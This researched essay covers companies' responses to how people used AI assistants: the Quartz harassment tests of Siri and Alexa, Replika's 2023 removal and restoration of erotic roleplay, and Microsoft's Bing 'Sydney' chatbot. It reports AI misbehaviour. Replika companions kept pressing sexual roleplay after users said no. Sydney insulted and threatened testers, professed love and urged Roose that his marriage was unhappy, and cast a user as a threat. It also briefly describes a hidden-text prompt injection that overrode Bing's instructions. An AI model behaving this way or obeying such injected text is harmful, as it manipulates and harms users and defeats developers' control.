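For a 2017 Quartz investigation, a reporter spent weeks directing sexual insults and demands at Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Home and writing down the replies. Alexa responded to several insults by thanking the reporter for the feedback. Siri's first answer to "You're a bitch" was "I'd blush if I could". Siri told the reporter to stop only after some sexual comments had been repeated eight times. Repeating "You are a giraffe" didn't trigger that reply, so Apple had apparently written it for harassment and set it to appear only after many repetitions.

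Quartz argued that coy or grateful answers taught users to expect women in service jobs to put up with abuse, though its test could not show that anyone treated women worse as a result. The test did show that staff had written specific answers to some of the insults, so the companies had anticipated them.

Amazon told Quartz at the time that Alexa's replies recognised and discouraged insults without being snarky. Within a few months, in spring 2017, the writers introduced a "disengage mode", in which Alexa answered sexually explicit remarks with "I'm not going to respond to that" or expressed doubt about what the user had hoped to achieve. Amazon did not announce the change. When Quartz asked about it the following year for *Amazon's Alexa is now a feminist*, a spokesperson attributed it to "customer and engagement feedback".

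A petition with more than 17,000 signatures asked Apple and Amazon to make their assistants resist harassment, but it began in late 2017, too late to have caused the new replies. Quartz's first article may have caused them. Amazon already knew about the insults, since it had written answers to them, but the publicity was new. Amazon's own explanation, "customer feedback", is also plausible, and that feedback could include complaints from people who had read the article. No dated internal record has settled the question.

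Apple also dropped the blushing line, a change that Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases* attributes to Quartz's investigation. According to Gendered Innovations, a project at Stanford University, the new reply to the same insult was "I don't know how to respond to that". UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, made the old line famous in 2019, after Apple had removed it, by naming its report on gender and digital skills *I'd Blush If I Could*.

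UN News' *Are robots sexist?* explains that UNESCO blamed the assistants' submissive manner on a lack of women in technical teams. That can only be part of the explanation, since women such as Harrison at Microsoft and Houston at Amazon helped shape the replies. The commercial motive was at least as important. Houston told Refinery29 that one of her team's main rules was "Alexa doesn't upset her customers". UNESCO based its concern partly on an estimate that at least 5% of interactions with assistants were sexually explicit. That matches the figure from Robin Labs, whose users were mostly drivers, so it may be a poor guide to how people use Siri or Alexa at home.

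Apple's internal guidelines for Siri show a similar wish to avoid offence. They date from June 2018, almost a year before UNESCO's report, and a contractor leaked them to *The Guardian* in 2019. Engadget's *Apple rewrote Siri to dodge questions about feminism and #MeToo* (2019) reports that Apple told staff that "in nearly all cases, Siri doesn't have a point of view" and described Siri as "non-human", "placeless" and "genderless". The Next Web's *Apple wants Siri to stay neutral on feminism* (2019) lists the three permitted ways of handling a sensitive subject: "don't engage", "deflect" and "inform". Apple's spokesperson said the company preferred to give factual, inclusive answers rather than opinions.

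Amazon and Apple responded to the same critics with nearly opposite scripts. By the end of 2017 Alexa said it was a feminist, whereas Apple instructed its staff in internal guidelines to keep Siri neutral. Those guidelines are better evidence of Apple's motives than a press statement. They suggest that Apple rewrote Siri's responses because of public controversy, and they show no sign that users' emotional involvement had surprised anyone.

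### Parents and receptionists

In 2018 parents complained that children who gave orders to a smart speaker all day were not learning manners. Catrin Morris, a mother in Washington, told Shulevitz that she was horrified by the insults her daughters barked at Alexa when it played the wrong song. That spring, Amazon introduced Magic Word, a feature that rewarded politeness. If a child asked for the weather forecast and said "please", Alexa would add "Thanks for asking so nicely", according to the BBC's *Amazon Alexa to reward kids who say*. Google announced a similar feature, Pretty Please, which reminded children to "say the magic word".

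In 2017 the toymaker Mattel had proposed a stricter speaker that would obey only polite requests, but it abandoned the product. Amazon chose praise because child development experts had advised that refusing to answer "is not useful with kids and doesn't work", according to a spokesperson's statement quoted by New Atlas. University of Michigan's *Will Alexa ruin your kids?* (2018) reports that many psychologists thought parents were worrying too much about politeness to machines. Amazon and Google responded to anxious customers without waiting for proof of harm.

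Google misjudged the public more obviously that May, when it demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephones businesses to make bookings. The company played recordings of Duplex saying "um" and "mm-hmm" in calls to a hair salon and a restaurant. Neither receptionist realised the caller was a machine. Google presented this as an achievement, but many commentators considered it deceptive, and it seemed to break the rule Coats had described, that the Assistant should never pretend to be a person. Google then clarified that Duplex would always identify itself. The objections came from people who had only heard the recordings, so Google could not have foreseen them from private logs of customers' conversations.

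### Declarations of love in 2026

In 2025 Amazon launched Alexa+, which uses large language models to compose a new reply each time instead of choosing one written in advance. Writers can still set the tone, but correcting a bad answer now means changing the model's instructions or training and then testing many possible conversations. *The Alexa Personality*, Amazon's undated guide for outside developers, says that Alexa will respond to "I love you" but should put the requested task first, and should be warm without being "chummy" or "fawning". This guidance is more restrained than the personality team's hope that customers would come to see Alexa as a companion.

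Amazon's publicity has changed less. Before Valentine's Day in 2026, Amazon announced that people in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had told Alexa "I love you" more than 170,000 times in 90 days. The company had been counting marriage proposals since at least 2016, so these romantic interactions are very unlikely to have surprised it, although tbreak's *Alexa's most awkward moments* (2026) called them surprising.

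## Replika and the removal of erotic roleplay in 2023

Replika is a companion app from Luka, a San Francisco company. Each user designs an artificial character, and some talk to theirs for years. Users often meant it when they declared their love, unlike many of the people who proposed to Alexa. In early February 2023, without warning, Luka stopped the characters from taking part in erotic roleplay, the sexual conversations many users had with them. Users described the result as rejection or bereavement. Seven weeks later, Luka let existing users go back to the old version.

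### How a friend became a partner

Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder and its chief executive at the time, knew early on that even a crude chatbot could move people. Before Replika, her team tested a banking assistant in small Russian towns, where a glass factory worker cried and said that nobody talked to her that way. Kuyda told the story in *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded in early 2023. She had concluded that such a product depended on "human vulnerabilities" as well as technology. After a friend died in a car accident in 2015, she built a chatbot in the friend's memory, and Replika grew partly out of it.

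Luka opened Replika to the public in 2017. At first, staff scripted some of the app's replies, and software chose others by finding the best match in a stored collection. A language model generated only about a tenth. By 2023 it generated about nine tenths, so nobody at Luka had seen most replies before users read them. If a user flirted, the model could flirt back. Kuyda later told Vice that Replikas were also "taking these conversations further".

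By Kuyda's account, a minority of users had gone well beyond flirting by about 2018, and Luka's first reaction was to forbid it. Users then told the company what she called "really heartbreaking stories". Some had disabilities that kept them out of relationships, some had suddenly lost a partner, and others were unhappy with the partner they had. Luka relented and focused its safety work on self-harm, suicidal behaviour and minors. She stressed that this happened long before the company charged for the app. The replies were probably still mostly scripted, so generated text cannot fully explain the romances.

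In 2023 Kuyda estimated that about 40% of users wanted a romantic partner. She said this had taken the company "a little bit by surprise" and added, "We should have known better." She pointed out that a man falls in love with a machine in nearly every film about artificial intelligence, and suggested that Luka had overlooked this because women led the company and its product team. Many of the users who wanted romance were women.

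Kuyda was recalling this about five years later, but there are reasons to believe her. She volunteered it in the first of two interviews, before the hosts had asked about the removal of erotic roleplay, and it makes her look careless. She also claimed only to have misjudged which emotions people would bring to Replika. She had expected them to become emotionally involved with it, since that was the purpose of the product.

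### What Luka advertised and sold

Surprise in 2018 does not explain what the company did afterwards. Kuyda said in the second interview that Luka had never promoted or positioned Replika as a sexual product, but Vice described advertisements for the paid version that offered "NSFW" (not safe for work) content and "spicy selfies", often aimed at single people. Users collected these advertisements as proof, and The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* reproduces one that promotes flirting and roleplay. giovanh (2023), in *Replika your money or your wife*, quotes a user who complained in February 2023 that Luka had removed "a feature that was heavily advertised".

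Kuyda told the Reuters reporter Tong, in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, that Luka had briefly advertised "NSFW" pictures during a short experiment with sending users "hot selfies". She did not consider the pictures sexual, because the characters were not fully naked, and she disputed that Replika had lured users with promises of sex. Artem Rodichev, who had worked at Replika for seven years and led its AI work, told Tong that sexting was part of the business model. He said the company put more emphasis on it after realising that it could bring in subscriptions. Rodichev was by then running another chatbot company, so he too had a business interest in the matter.

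The product's design tends to support Rodichev. For $69.99 a year, subscribers could make their Replika a romantic partner. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) quotes the description of the "spouse" setting, which invited users to "Exchange vows and roleplay married life". In an article carried by Longreads, a Norwegian woman in her fifties told a journalist that she had "married" her companion, Max, by changing his status from boyfriend to husband and buying a ring in the app's store. Luka later told Italy's data protection authority that it had placed all adult content behind a paywall.

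In reply, Kuyda pointed to the other features her staff of about 100 had built, including better memory, three-dimensional avatars, rooms to decorate, and wellness exercises designed with clinical psychologists. She said Luka could have been making tens of millions of dollars a month if she had wanted an adult product. This is a reasonable argument that sex was not the company's plan, but it does not show that the company was unaware of what it was selling, because it had chosen to put erotic roleplay behind a paywall.

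Luka also heard from users who wanted less sexual content. In 2021, according to Vice, some complained that their Replikas had become sexually aggressive and kept trying to start roleplay after the users said no. A few reviewers wrote that this happened even though they had told the app they were underage, or even though they were using the free version, which was not supposed to include erotic content. Jezebel's *Replika the AI companion who cares* quotes a one-star rating that began "My ai sexually harassed me". Luka therefore had a safety problem before February 2023, whether or not that was why it removed erotic roleplay.

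### The warning inside OpenAI

OpenAI staff had worried about Replika three years earlier. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, Replika was one of the outside developers using OpenAI's language model through an API, which let their software send text to the model and receive replies. The New York Times investigation in Khaleej Times reports that OpenAI's safety and policy researchers looked more closely at Replika when its use boomed during the pandemic.

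A similar reaction, on a smaller scale than in 2023, followed when Luka began charging for erotic messages on Replika. Distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions, even though Luka had not taken the companions away. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled that users said they relied on them "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies".

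Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, was alarmed that people in a fragile state were trusting a model that nobody had trained to give therapy. When she tested it with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees then argued in memos and on Slack about companionship and emotional manipulation. Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model. Their opponents said adults should be free to do as they liked.

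Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". Neither Krueger nor Adler is reported as saying which company ended the arrangement or whether the debate was the reason. The ban addressed only part of the problem. Krueger's tests had also exposed bad answers about suicide and eating disorders, and she worried more broadly about training chatbots "to engage with people and keep them coming back", which a companion could do without ever mentioning sex. Replika continued to operate, and by 2023 Luka was telling regulators that it designed its own models.

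Krueger said years later that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Memos and messages from the time make this better evidence of foresight than most later claims, although the employees who disagreed with her made an argument about adults' freedom that later events did not refute. The record also makes it harder to excuse OpenAI for waiting until October 2025 to add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, five years after its staff had debated users' dependence on Replika. That same autumn, the company was planning to lift the ban on erotic conversations for adults.

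### February and March 2023

On 2 February 2023 the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, signed an urgent order against Luka. Journalists had tested Replika and reported that it gave sexual or otherwise unsuitable replies to children. *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) found that the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did nothing if a user then said outright that they were a child. The Garante was also concerned about emotionally fragile adults, because Replika offered to improve people's moods and calm their anxiety.

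The order prohibited Luka from processing the personal data of users in Italy. Pollina and Coulter (2023) reported it the next day in *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*. The prohibition applied as soon as Luka received the order, which gave the company 20 days to explain what it had done. Some later accounts incorrectly say Luka had about three weeks to comply. Luka blocked the app in Italy.

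Within days, users in other countries found that their companions would no longer respond to sexual advances. *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users* describes blunt requests from companions to change the subject. Another standard reply was "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." According to giovanh, the filter replaced the model's own replies with these scripted lines whenever the user or the companion approached a forbidden subject, and it also caught conversations that were not sexual. Luka had written the refusals in the companion's voice, so users experienced the company's policy as a change in their partner's feelings.

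Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leathermaker in Denver, had spent three years with a Replika called Lily Rose, and the two were "married" in the app. He told Tong that she was "a shell of her former self" and that what broke his heart was that "she knows it". Sometimes he saw glimpses of the old personality before she turned cold again. He attributed this to further changes in the code, and De Freitas and colleagues also think Luka may have adjusted the filter several times. Another user, Andrew McCarroll, said the company had "basically lobotomized" his Replika and that "the person I knew is gone".

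Some users felt they had lost more than erotic roleplay. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artists memorial* quotes one who missed "a loving companion who was happy and excited to see me" at every login. The Norwegian woman said Max had helped her manage lifelong social anxiety, depression and panic attacks. Moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted suicide-prevention resources.

Luka gave users no public warning. A week after the order, the administrator of a Facebook group for Replika users announced that the company had confirmed the end of erotic chat, and some subscribers reported receiving refunds.

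When The Cognitive Revolution's host asked Kuyda whether the outcry had surprised her, she replied, "We knew it." She said that when Luka once removed a minor feature that let users choose a profile picture for their Replika, "the outcry was insane", with a flood of one-star reviews and complaints as loud as those over erotic roleplay. By her own account, then, Kuyda expected users to be upset, yet the company removed a far more intimate feature without telling them first. She may still have misjudged the scale of the distress, since in February she described the upset users as "a small minority".

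On 24 March Kuyda took a different tone in a Reddit post that Vice quoted. She told users that Replika had been the most supportive relationship some of them had ever had. She acknowledged that after the update "your Replika changed, its personality was gone", and that the abruptness had been "incredibly hurtful" for many. Anyone with an account from before 1 February could now return to the earlier version.

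### What came back, and for whom

News reports from that month can seem to contradict each other because Luka changed its policy between them. Tong's article, last updated on 21 March, said that Replika no longer allowed adult content. Vice reported a few days later that erotic roleplay was back, but Mozilla Foundation's privacy review, *Replika*, describes the restoration as being "for legacy users only".

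Luka confirmed this to the Garante in a letter of 31 March, summarised in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). The company wrote that sexual conversations were available to users who had been active on 1 February 2023 and closed to new ones, and in May it repeated that it had disabled explicit content for new users. One small discrepancy remains. Vice referred to accounts opened before 1 February and Luka to users active on that date, so it is unclear what happened to someone with an old, dormant account. Users in Italy had neither version because the app was still blocked there.

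### Did the Italian order cause the filter?

Kuyda told Tong that the change had nothing to do with the Italian ban or with investors, and told The Cognitive Revolution, "No one pressured us at all." She said that generated replies had become too capable for Luka to make an unfiltered app safe, and that a product where one person talks about her grandchildren could not also be a place for explicit sex. She wanted to stay within "the PG-13 zone", where romance was acceptable. She also said that Luka had accepted a small fall in revenue.

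The text of the order gives her some support. It applied only to Italy, where Luka complied by blocking the app, so the order did not require the company to filter conversations outside Italy. Luka's cut-off date of 1 February was also the day before the Garante acted, which would fit a change already under way, though the first of the month is a natural date to choose for other reasons.

Other evidence suggests that Luka added the filter because of the Garante's order. De Freitas and colleagues describe the filter as a response to the order, and the two came close together. In its letter of 31 March, Luka listed the limit on sexual conversations among the steps it had taken with specific reference to the Garante's decision. However, Luka was asking the Garante to lift the ban, so it had good reason to list anything that might help.

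Some of Kuyda's other statements about safety do not match the regulator's findings. She said on the podcast that the app had always been "age-gated", meaning it checked users' ages, and Luka later told the Garante the same. The Garante found no such check in operation on 2 February 2023. Kuyda also said Luka had moved away from mental wellness advertising to avoid attracting vulnerable people, but Luka still offered help with stress and anxiety on the app's website and in its store listings.

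Kuyda most likely already wanted to limit sexual content, and the Italian order probably made her act sooner and more abruptly than she otherwise would have, though no dated internal record has shown this. Either way, surprise at users' romantic feelings can hardly have prompted the filter, since Luka had known about them for about five years.

Users' reactions are much more likely to have caused the reversal in March. Kuyda addressed her announcement to the people who had written about their loss, and the Garante had not asked for erotic content to return. Luka also had a financial reason, because about 250,000 of its two million users paid for subscriptions and some were demanding refunds.

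### A second app, an old version and a fine

In the same post, Kuyda said that Luka would consult psychologists and relationship experts to develop a separate app for romantic relationships. The company released it that June as Blush, a dating simulator. Kuyda had argued for such a separation in February, when she complained that Replika was turning into a "Swiss knife".

By keeping the old version of Replika available alongside the new one, Luka addressed users' grief more directly than if it had relaxed the filter for everyone. Users who had watched their companions change wanted the same companions back, and many no longer trusted an update to restore them.

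In Italy, the regulator's influence is much easier to trace. In June 2023 Luka committed to offering Italian users a free version and a paid one with romantic but not sexual content. The same month the Garante agreed to suspend its ban if Luka met six conditions, including an age check on every registration page and a way for users to report inappropriate replies. Luka also introduced a 24-hour delay so that children who had been refused could not immediately enter a different date of birth.

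These checks were easy to evade. When the Garante's staff retested them, they found that a child could register with a false date of birth and later enter the real one without losing access. The delay did not work in a browser's private mode. In a press release of 19 May 2025, the Garante announced a fine of €5 million and a new investigation into how Luka trained its models. Luka appealed, and a year later the Garante still listed the appeal as pending.

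The Garante fined Luka for failing to identify a legal basis for using people's data, for an inadequate privacy policy, and for having no age checks in February 2023. It did not penalise Luka for encouraging attachment or for suddenly changing companions that people were attached to. Data protection law gave the Garante a way to protect children from Replika, but offered very little to an adult like Butterworth.

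### How close users felt, and what they thought they had lost

De Freitas and colleagues used mostly surveys and experiments to try to measure the bond that Luka had disturbed. In their first study, 101 people recruited from Replika forums on Reddit rated eight relationships, including those with a stranger, a colleague, a close friend, a close relative, a favourite brand and their Replika. They said how much they could count on each one and how satisfied they were with it. To show how close they felt, they chose one of seven pictures of two circles, each with more overlap than the last.

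Replika scored higher than everything except a close family member on all three measures. Participants felt closer to it than to a close human friend. However, these were devoted users, 72% of whom had monthly subscriptions. They also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so the researchers suggested that they were more reclusive than most people. Users like these are the most likely to be hurt by an update, but the result is weak evidence about people who try Replika for a week.

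For the second study, Kuyda helped the researchers recruit 120 users through Replika's official forums. Participants rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn if each of seven things ceased to exist: their Replika, a pet, a car, and their favourite app, brand, game character and voice assistant. Replika averaged 64, below a pet at 75 but above all the others. The brand averaged 47.

The researchers also asked about disappointment, in case people were using "mourn" to mean "be annoyed". Replika scored 75 on that question, almost the same as a favourite app, so users expected to grieve more over losing Replika but not to be more disappointed. These were predictions, though, and people can be wrong about how they will react to a loss.

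To see how users actually reacted to the removal of erotic roleplay, the team collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. They used software to classify the posts' tone and treated 3 February as the date of the change. After that date, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Many of the apparently joyful posts were jokes, nostalgia or tips for getting round the filter. There was no similar shift towards negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023.

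Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. Posts containing phrases that suggested mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The researchers then read samples of posts. Of 100 that the software had labelled sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 connected it with losing their Replika altogether. Of 100 posts related to serious mental health effects, 34 explicitly described a struggle with mental health, and 24 of those blamed the loss.

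The distress was real, but automated counts overstate how many people felt it. The posts also cannot show what share of Replika's users were harmed, since contented users had less reason to write. The researchers acknowledged that this study could not prove that the update caused the distress, although many users explicitly said it did.

The researchers proposed that users grieved because they believed their original companion no longer existed. To test this, they ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Some imagined an update that left their companion unchanged, and others imagined one that made it cold and uninterested in them. Half of each group also read that they could return to the previous version.

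Without that option, people with a cold companion rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for those whose companion had not changed. The option to return lowered the first figure to 39 but raised the second to 16, possibly because the offer made people suspect a change they had not noticed. Participants' ratings of how far the companion had lost its identity statistically accounted for much of the link between coldness and mourning. The researchers had planned to test whether the option would soften grief once people felt the companion was gone. The results better fit a different explanation, that the option made people less likely to feel the companion was gone. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results.

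On this evidence, Luka's remedy probably helped but did not undo all the damage. Even with the option to restore the earlier version, participants who imagined their companion turning cold reported more than twice as much mourning as those who imagined it staying the same. The option in the experiment was also available immediately, whereas Replika's users waited seven weeks.

A final experiment with 302 people tested updates that a developer would call improvements. One made the companion better at understanding language and emotion. Participants rated their mourning at 21 on average, compared with 14 when nothing changed, and the sense that the companion had lost its identity rose from 18 to 46. The other update let the companion talk with more than 8,000 people at once while "deeply in love" with over 600 of them. Participants agreed that this version was technically more capable, but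 rated their mourning at 40.

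## Microsoft's Bing chatbot "Sydney", February 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a new version of its search engine, Bing, to a limited group of testers. It included a chatbot that ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, which Microsoft later confirmed was GPT-4. The developers had named the chatbot Sydney, and the name sometimes appeared in its replies. Within a week, testers were publishing conversations in which it had insulted or threatened them. On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each.

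### What Microsoft expected people to do

In its launch announcement, Microsoft (2023) estimated that half of the world's 10 billion daily search queries went unanswered because people were using search for tasks it wasn't suited to. Microsoft intended the chatbot for the more complicated queries, such as planning a trip or choosing a television.

Microsoft's *Bing preview experience guide*, a manual for testers, included sample conversations. In one, the user asks for trendy places to go in late April and then for somewhere closer to Seattle. In another, the user wants to plant more flowers and then asks where to buy them. Every sample in the guide's pages on chat is two messages long. Steve Woolgar would have called this configuring the user, in this case as someone with a practical task. The guide also advised testers to ask questions "as if you were talking to a person", by which Microsoft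 meant adding details and following up.

According to *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of the product's safety work, each time a user sent a message, Bing gave the model that message, the recent conversation, the top search results and a set of hidden instructions called the metaprompt. The model used all of these to write its reply. In a short exchange about coffee makers, most of that material would be search results and instructions, but after an hour of talk about feelings, much of it would be that conversation.

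### The first week

About eight days after the launch, Microsoft published a review of what it had learned, *The new Bing & Edge*. The company reported that 71% of testers had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up, and that people were using chat for "social entertainment", which it called "something we didn't fully envision".

That phrase is the clearest record of surprise in this case, because the company wrote it while events were unfolding. The admission did Microsoft little harm, though, since the company presented the unexpected use as a sign that the product had found a market. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* reported that the company had also "expressed surprise" at two-hour conversations, but Microsoft had only mentioned them, with an exclamation mark, while thanking its testers.

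The review acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or not in the tone Microsoft had designed. Microsoft believed this happened because a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes picked up the tone of the person asking. The writer Dan Sinker, whom Willison quotes in *29 posts tagged "bing"*, described the second effect: "If you start getting testy, it gets testy."

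The best-known of these conversations took place on the evening of 14 February. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), published in the New York Times, describes the two-hour exchange. Roose asked Bing about its rules, its wishes and what stressed it. Then he brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the mind that people hide, and asked the chatbot to be "as unfiltered as possible". Its reply included "I want to be alive." When it went on to write about engineering a virus and stealing nuclear access codes, a safety filter apparently deleted the message.

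About an hour into the conversation, the chatbot told Roose that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Roose replied that he was happily married. It insisted that he wasn't, and that he and his wife had just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and then went back to pleading with him. Roose understood how such models work and did not think this one was sentient, but he had trouble sleeping afterwards.

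Microsoft's explanation fits part of the published transcript quite well. The "I want to be alive" reply answered Roose's sixteenth message, just past the threshold of 15 in the company's review. He had also asked for something dark, and the chatbot had introduced its answer as an experiment. The declarations of love fit less well. Roose had been warm towards the chatbot, but he spent much of the second hour trying to change the subject, and a model that merely copied his tone would have dropped it too. The filter caught the material about weapons, a danger Microsoft had planned for, but not the messages attacking his marriage.

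Microsoft's account also does not explain why a confused model would become hostile or lovesick rather than dull. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen suggested that Microsoft had rushed out a model without the training on people's ratings of replies that OpenAI had used to make ChatGPT better behaved. This was speculation, though Willison had similar suspicions, and it would explain why ChatGPT's users were not reporting the same behavior.

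### Five questions, then six

On Friday 17 February, the day after Roose's column appeared, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. In another post, titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said that the vast majority of people found what they wanted within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. After the fifth turn, the user had to click a broom icon to clear the conversation and start a new one.

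The limit would have stopped Roose just before his sixth message, in which he asked the chatbot how it felt about its rules. It would also have stopped some uses Microsoft had recommended. The testers' guide suggested a ten-question quiz on 1990s pop culture, with Bing asking one question at a time.

Microsoft made other changes that it publicised less. According to press reports, Bing began ending conversations when people asked about its feelings, and new hidden instructions required it to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience.

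Many users were furious. Some found the product less useful, but others had liked Sydney and thought Microsoft had ruined it. Some of them believed it was sentient and said the company had "lobotomized" it, the same word Andrew McCarroll used about his Replika that winter. One fan, Cristiano Giardina, built a website called Bring Sydney Back. When Bing read the page, text in an invisible colour overrode Microsoft's instructions and brought back something like the old character.

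These people had known Sydney for ten days at most, and Microsoft had never offered it as a friend. Most of their reaction can hardly be called emotional attachment of the kind Replika's users felt. Still, the protests show that people could miss a personality that its developer regarded as a fault.

The following week, Microsoft said in *The new Bing and Edge* that it had set the original limits because of "a handful of cases" and that many users wanted longer chats back. It raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, and promised a choice of tone, which it introduced soon afterwards with three settings: Precise for short answers close to ordinary search, Creative for longer and chattier ones, and Balanced in between. Microsoft also added a counter showing how many turns users had left, adjusted replies that had seemed "defensive or adversarial", and said that Bing should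 now be more engaging.

The limits then rose every week or two. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reported that Microsoft raised the daily limit to 100 on 24 February. In March Microsoft allowed ten turns per session and 120 per day, then 15 and 150. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) dates the next increase, to 20 and 200, to 25 March. Microsoft eventually settled on 30 turns per session and 300 per day, so within months it was again allowing conversations twice as long as those that had first caused trouble. By then it had spent some time adjusting the model and had added a setting for users who wanted a livelier Bing.

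Publicity probably determined when the first limit came and how strict it was. Microsoft was already considering shorter conversations before Roose's column appeared. Its review had proposed a tool for starting afresh, and Scott had told Roose that the company might experiment with limits. But an optional tool is much milder than a cut-off after five questions, which Microsoft chose within a day of the column. Users' complaints then clearly influenced Microsoft's decision to relax the limit, since the company gave them as its reason.

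### Could a laboratory have found this?

The day after the conversation, Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president responsible for search, said in a radio report carried by WFAE (2023) that "there's only so much you can find" by testing in a lab, and that the company had no regrets. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later told Wired that to align a model with the world "you have to align it in the world" (repeated by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team). This is the reasoning behind iterative deployment, which OpenAI also follows.

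Scott's claim is too strong. Roose needed only an evening, some curiosity and access to the preview, and Microsoft could have paid a tester to spend an evening the same way. The company could have learned from laboratory testing what the model would write in such a conversation, though not how many people would want to have one or how they would feel about it afterwards.

Microsoft says it began red teaming GPT-4 with OpenAI in the late summer of 2022 and put Bing itself through many further rounds before the preview. It also describes a method of simulating conversations that it was using by April 2023. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harm, and a second chatbot played the user. GPT-4 then labelled the results, following guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with people's. This method covers far more conversations than human testers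 could, but only of the kinds that the experts thought to write down. Microsoft's examples of harms are ways of getting round the model's rules, harmful content, and statements unsupported by the search results, and Sydney's repeated declarations of love do not fit easily into any of these categories.

When Microsoft first relaxed the chat limits, it wrote that such "long and intricate chat sessions" were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". This came close to conceding that the gap lay in how it tested, since Microsoft could have run longer tests.

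Some of what happened does support Scott. Marvin von Hagen, a student, published Bing's hidden instructions on Twitter two days after the launch. When he later asked Bing what it thought of him, it searched the web, found his tweet and described him as a threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". Bing could read about itself only once people were writing about it. A tester might have planted a fake article to see how Bing responded, but overlooking that test is more excusable than failing to try a two-hour chat.

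It also seems likely that someone at Microsoft could have foreseen people talking to a chatbot for fun. Users had asked Cortana about its sex life and whether there was a god. In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that conversations with XiaoIce, the company's companion chatbot in China, averaged 23 turns, well beyond the point at which Bing began to go wrong. The people who built Bing may not have had XiaoIce in mind, because they thought they were building a search engine. If so, they were really surprised, but because they had overlooked what their colleagues already knew.

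### The complaints from India

Microsoft had already been testing Sydney with users for some time. A Microsoft spokesperson told Matsakis (2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*) that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models.

On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch and a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot was misbehaving. Fortune (2023) names the user as Deepa Gupta. The replies Gupta copied into the post, such as "you are irrelevant and doomed", closely resemble those that shocked people in February. When Gupta tried to give feedback, the chatbot wrote "I do not learn or change from your feedback" and described itself as "perfect and superior".

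Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Matsakis recounts that the customer service representative on the forum did not seem to know what the users were talking about, and asked whether this was "regarding a Bing issue". Microsoft has since closed the forum, but Willison links to an archived copy of the thread.

The post is unlikely to be a hoax, because its author used the chatbot's code name (spelled "Sidney" in the title) months before the name became widely known. It is less certain whether the post was a warning about the same system. Microsoft told Futurism's *Beta Busted* that Sydney was an old code name for a feature based on earlier models. However, Microsoft had been working with GPT-4 since the summer, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the company had tried an early version in India that winter. The replies were also similar,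 which suggests that the two systems were closely related.

Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing's technology, had not known about the complaint. On 19 February he wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". A reader pasted a fuller, unattributed text containing the same words into the comments on a newsletter by the psychologist Gary Marcus. That text calls the problem "a genuine surprise", says the team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and responsible AI, and identifies the markets as "mostly India and Indonesia".

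Willison publicised the forum thread the next day. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. He probably believed what he first wrote, since anyone could check it and he had to correct it within days. His statement is therefore decent evidence that he was surprised. It is also evidence that the surprise was avoidable, because the complaint was on Microsoft's own website but nobody had passed it on to the people deciding when to launch. Matsakis thought executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but not for being unaware that chatbots tend to behave erratically when users provoke them.

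In June 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had given Microsoft a more direct warning, advising it not to rush GPT-4 into Bing. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, OpenAI had wanted more training first. Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early* adds that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. Those sources spoke after the launch's outcome was known, and if they came from OpenAI, they had a reason to place the blame elsewhere.

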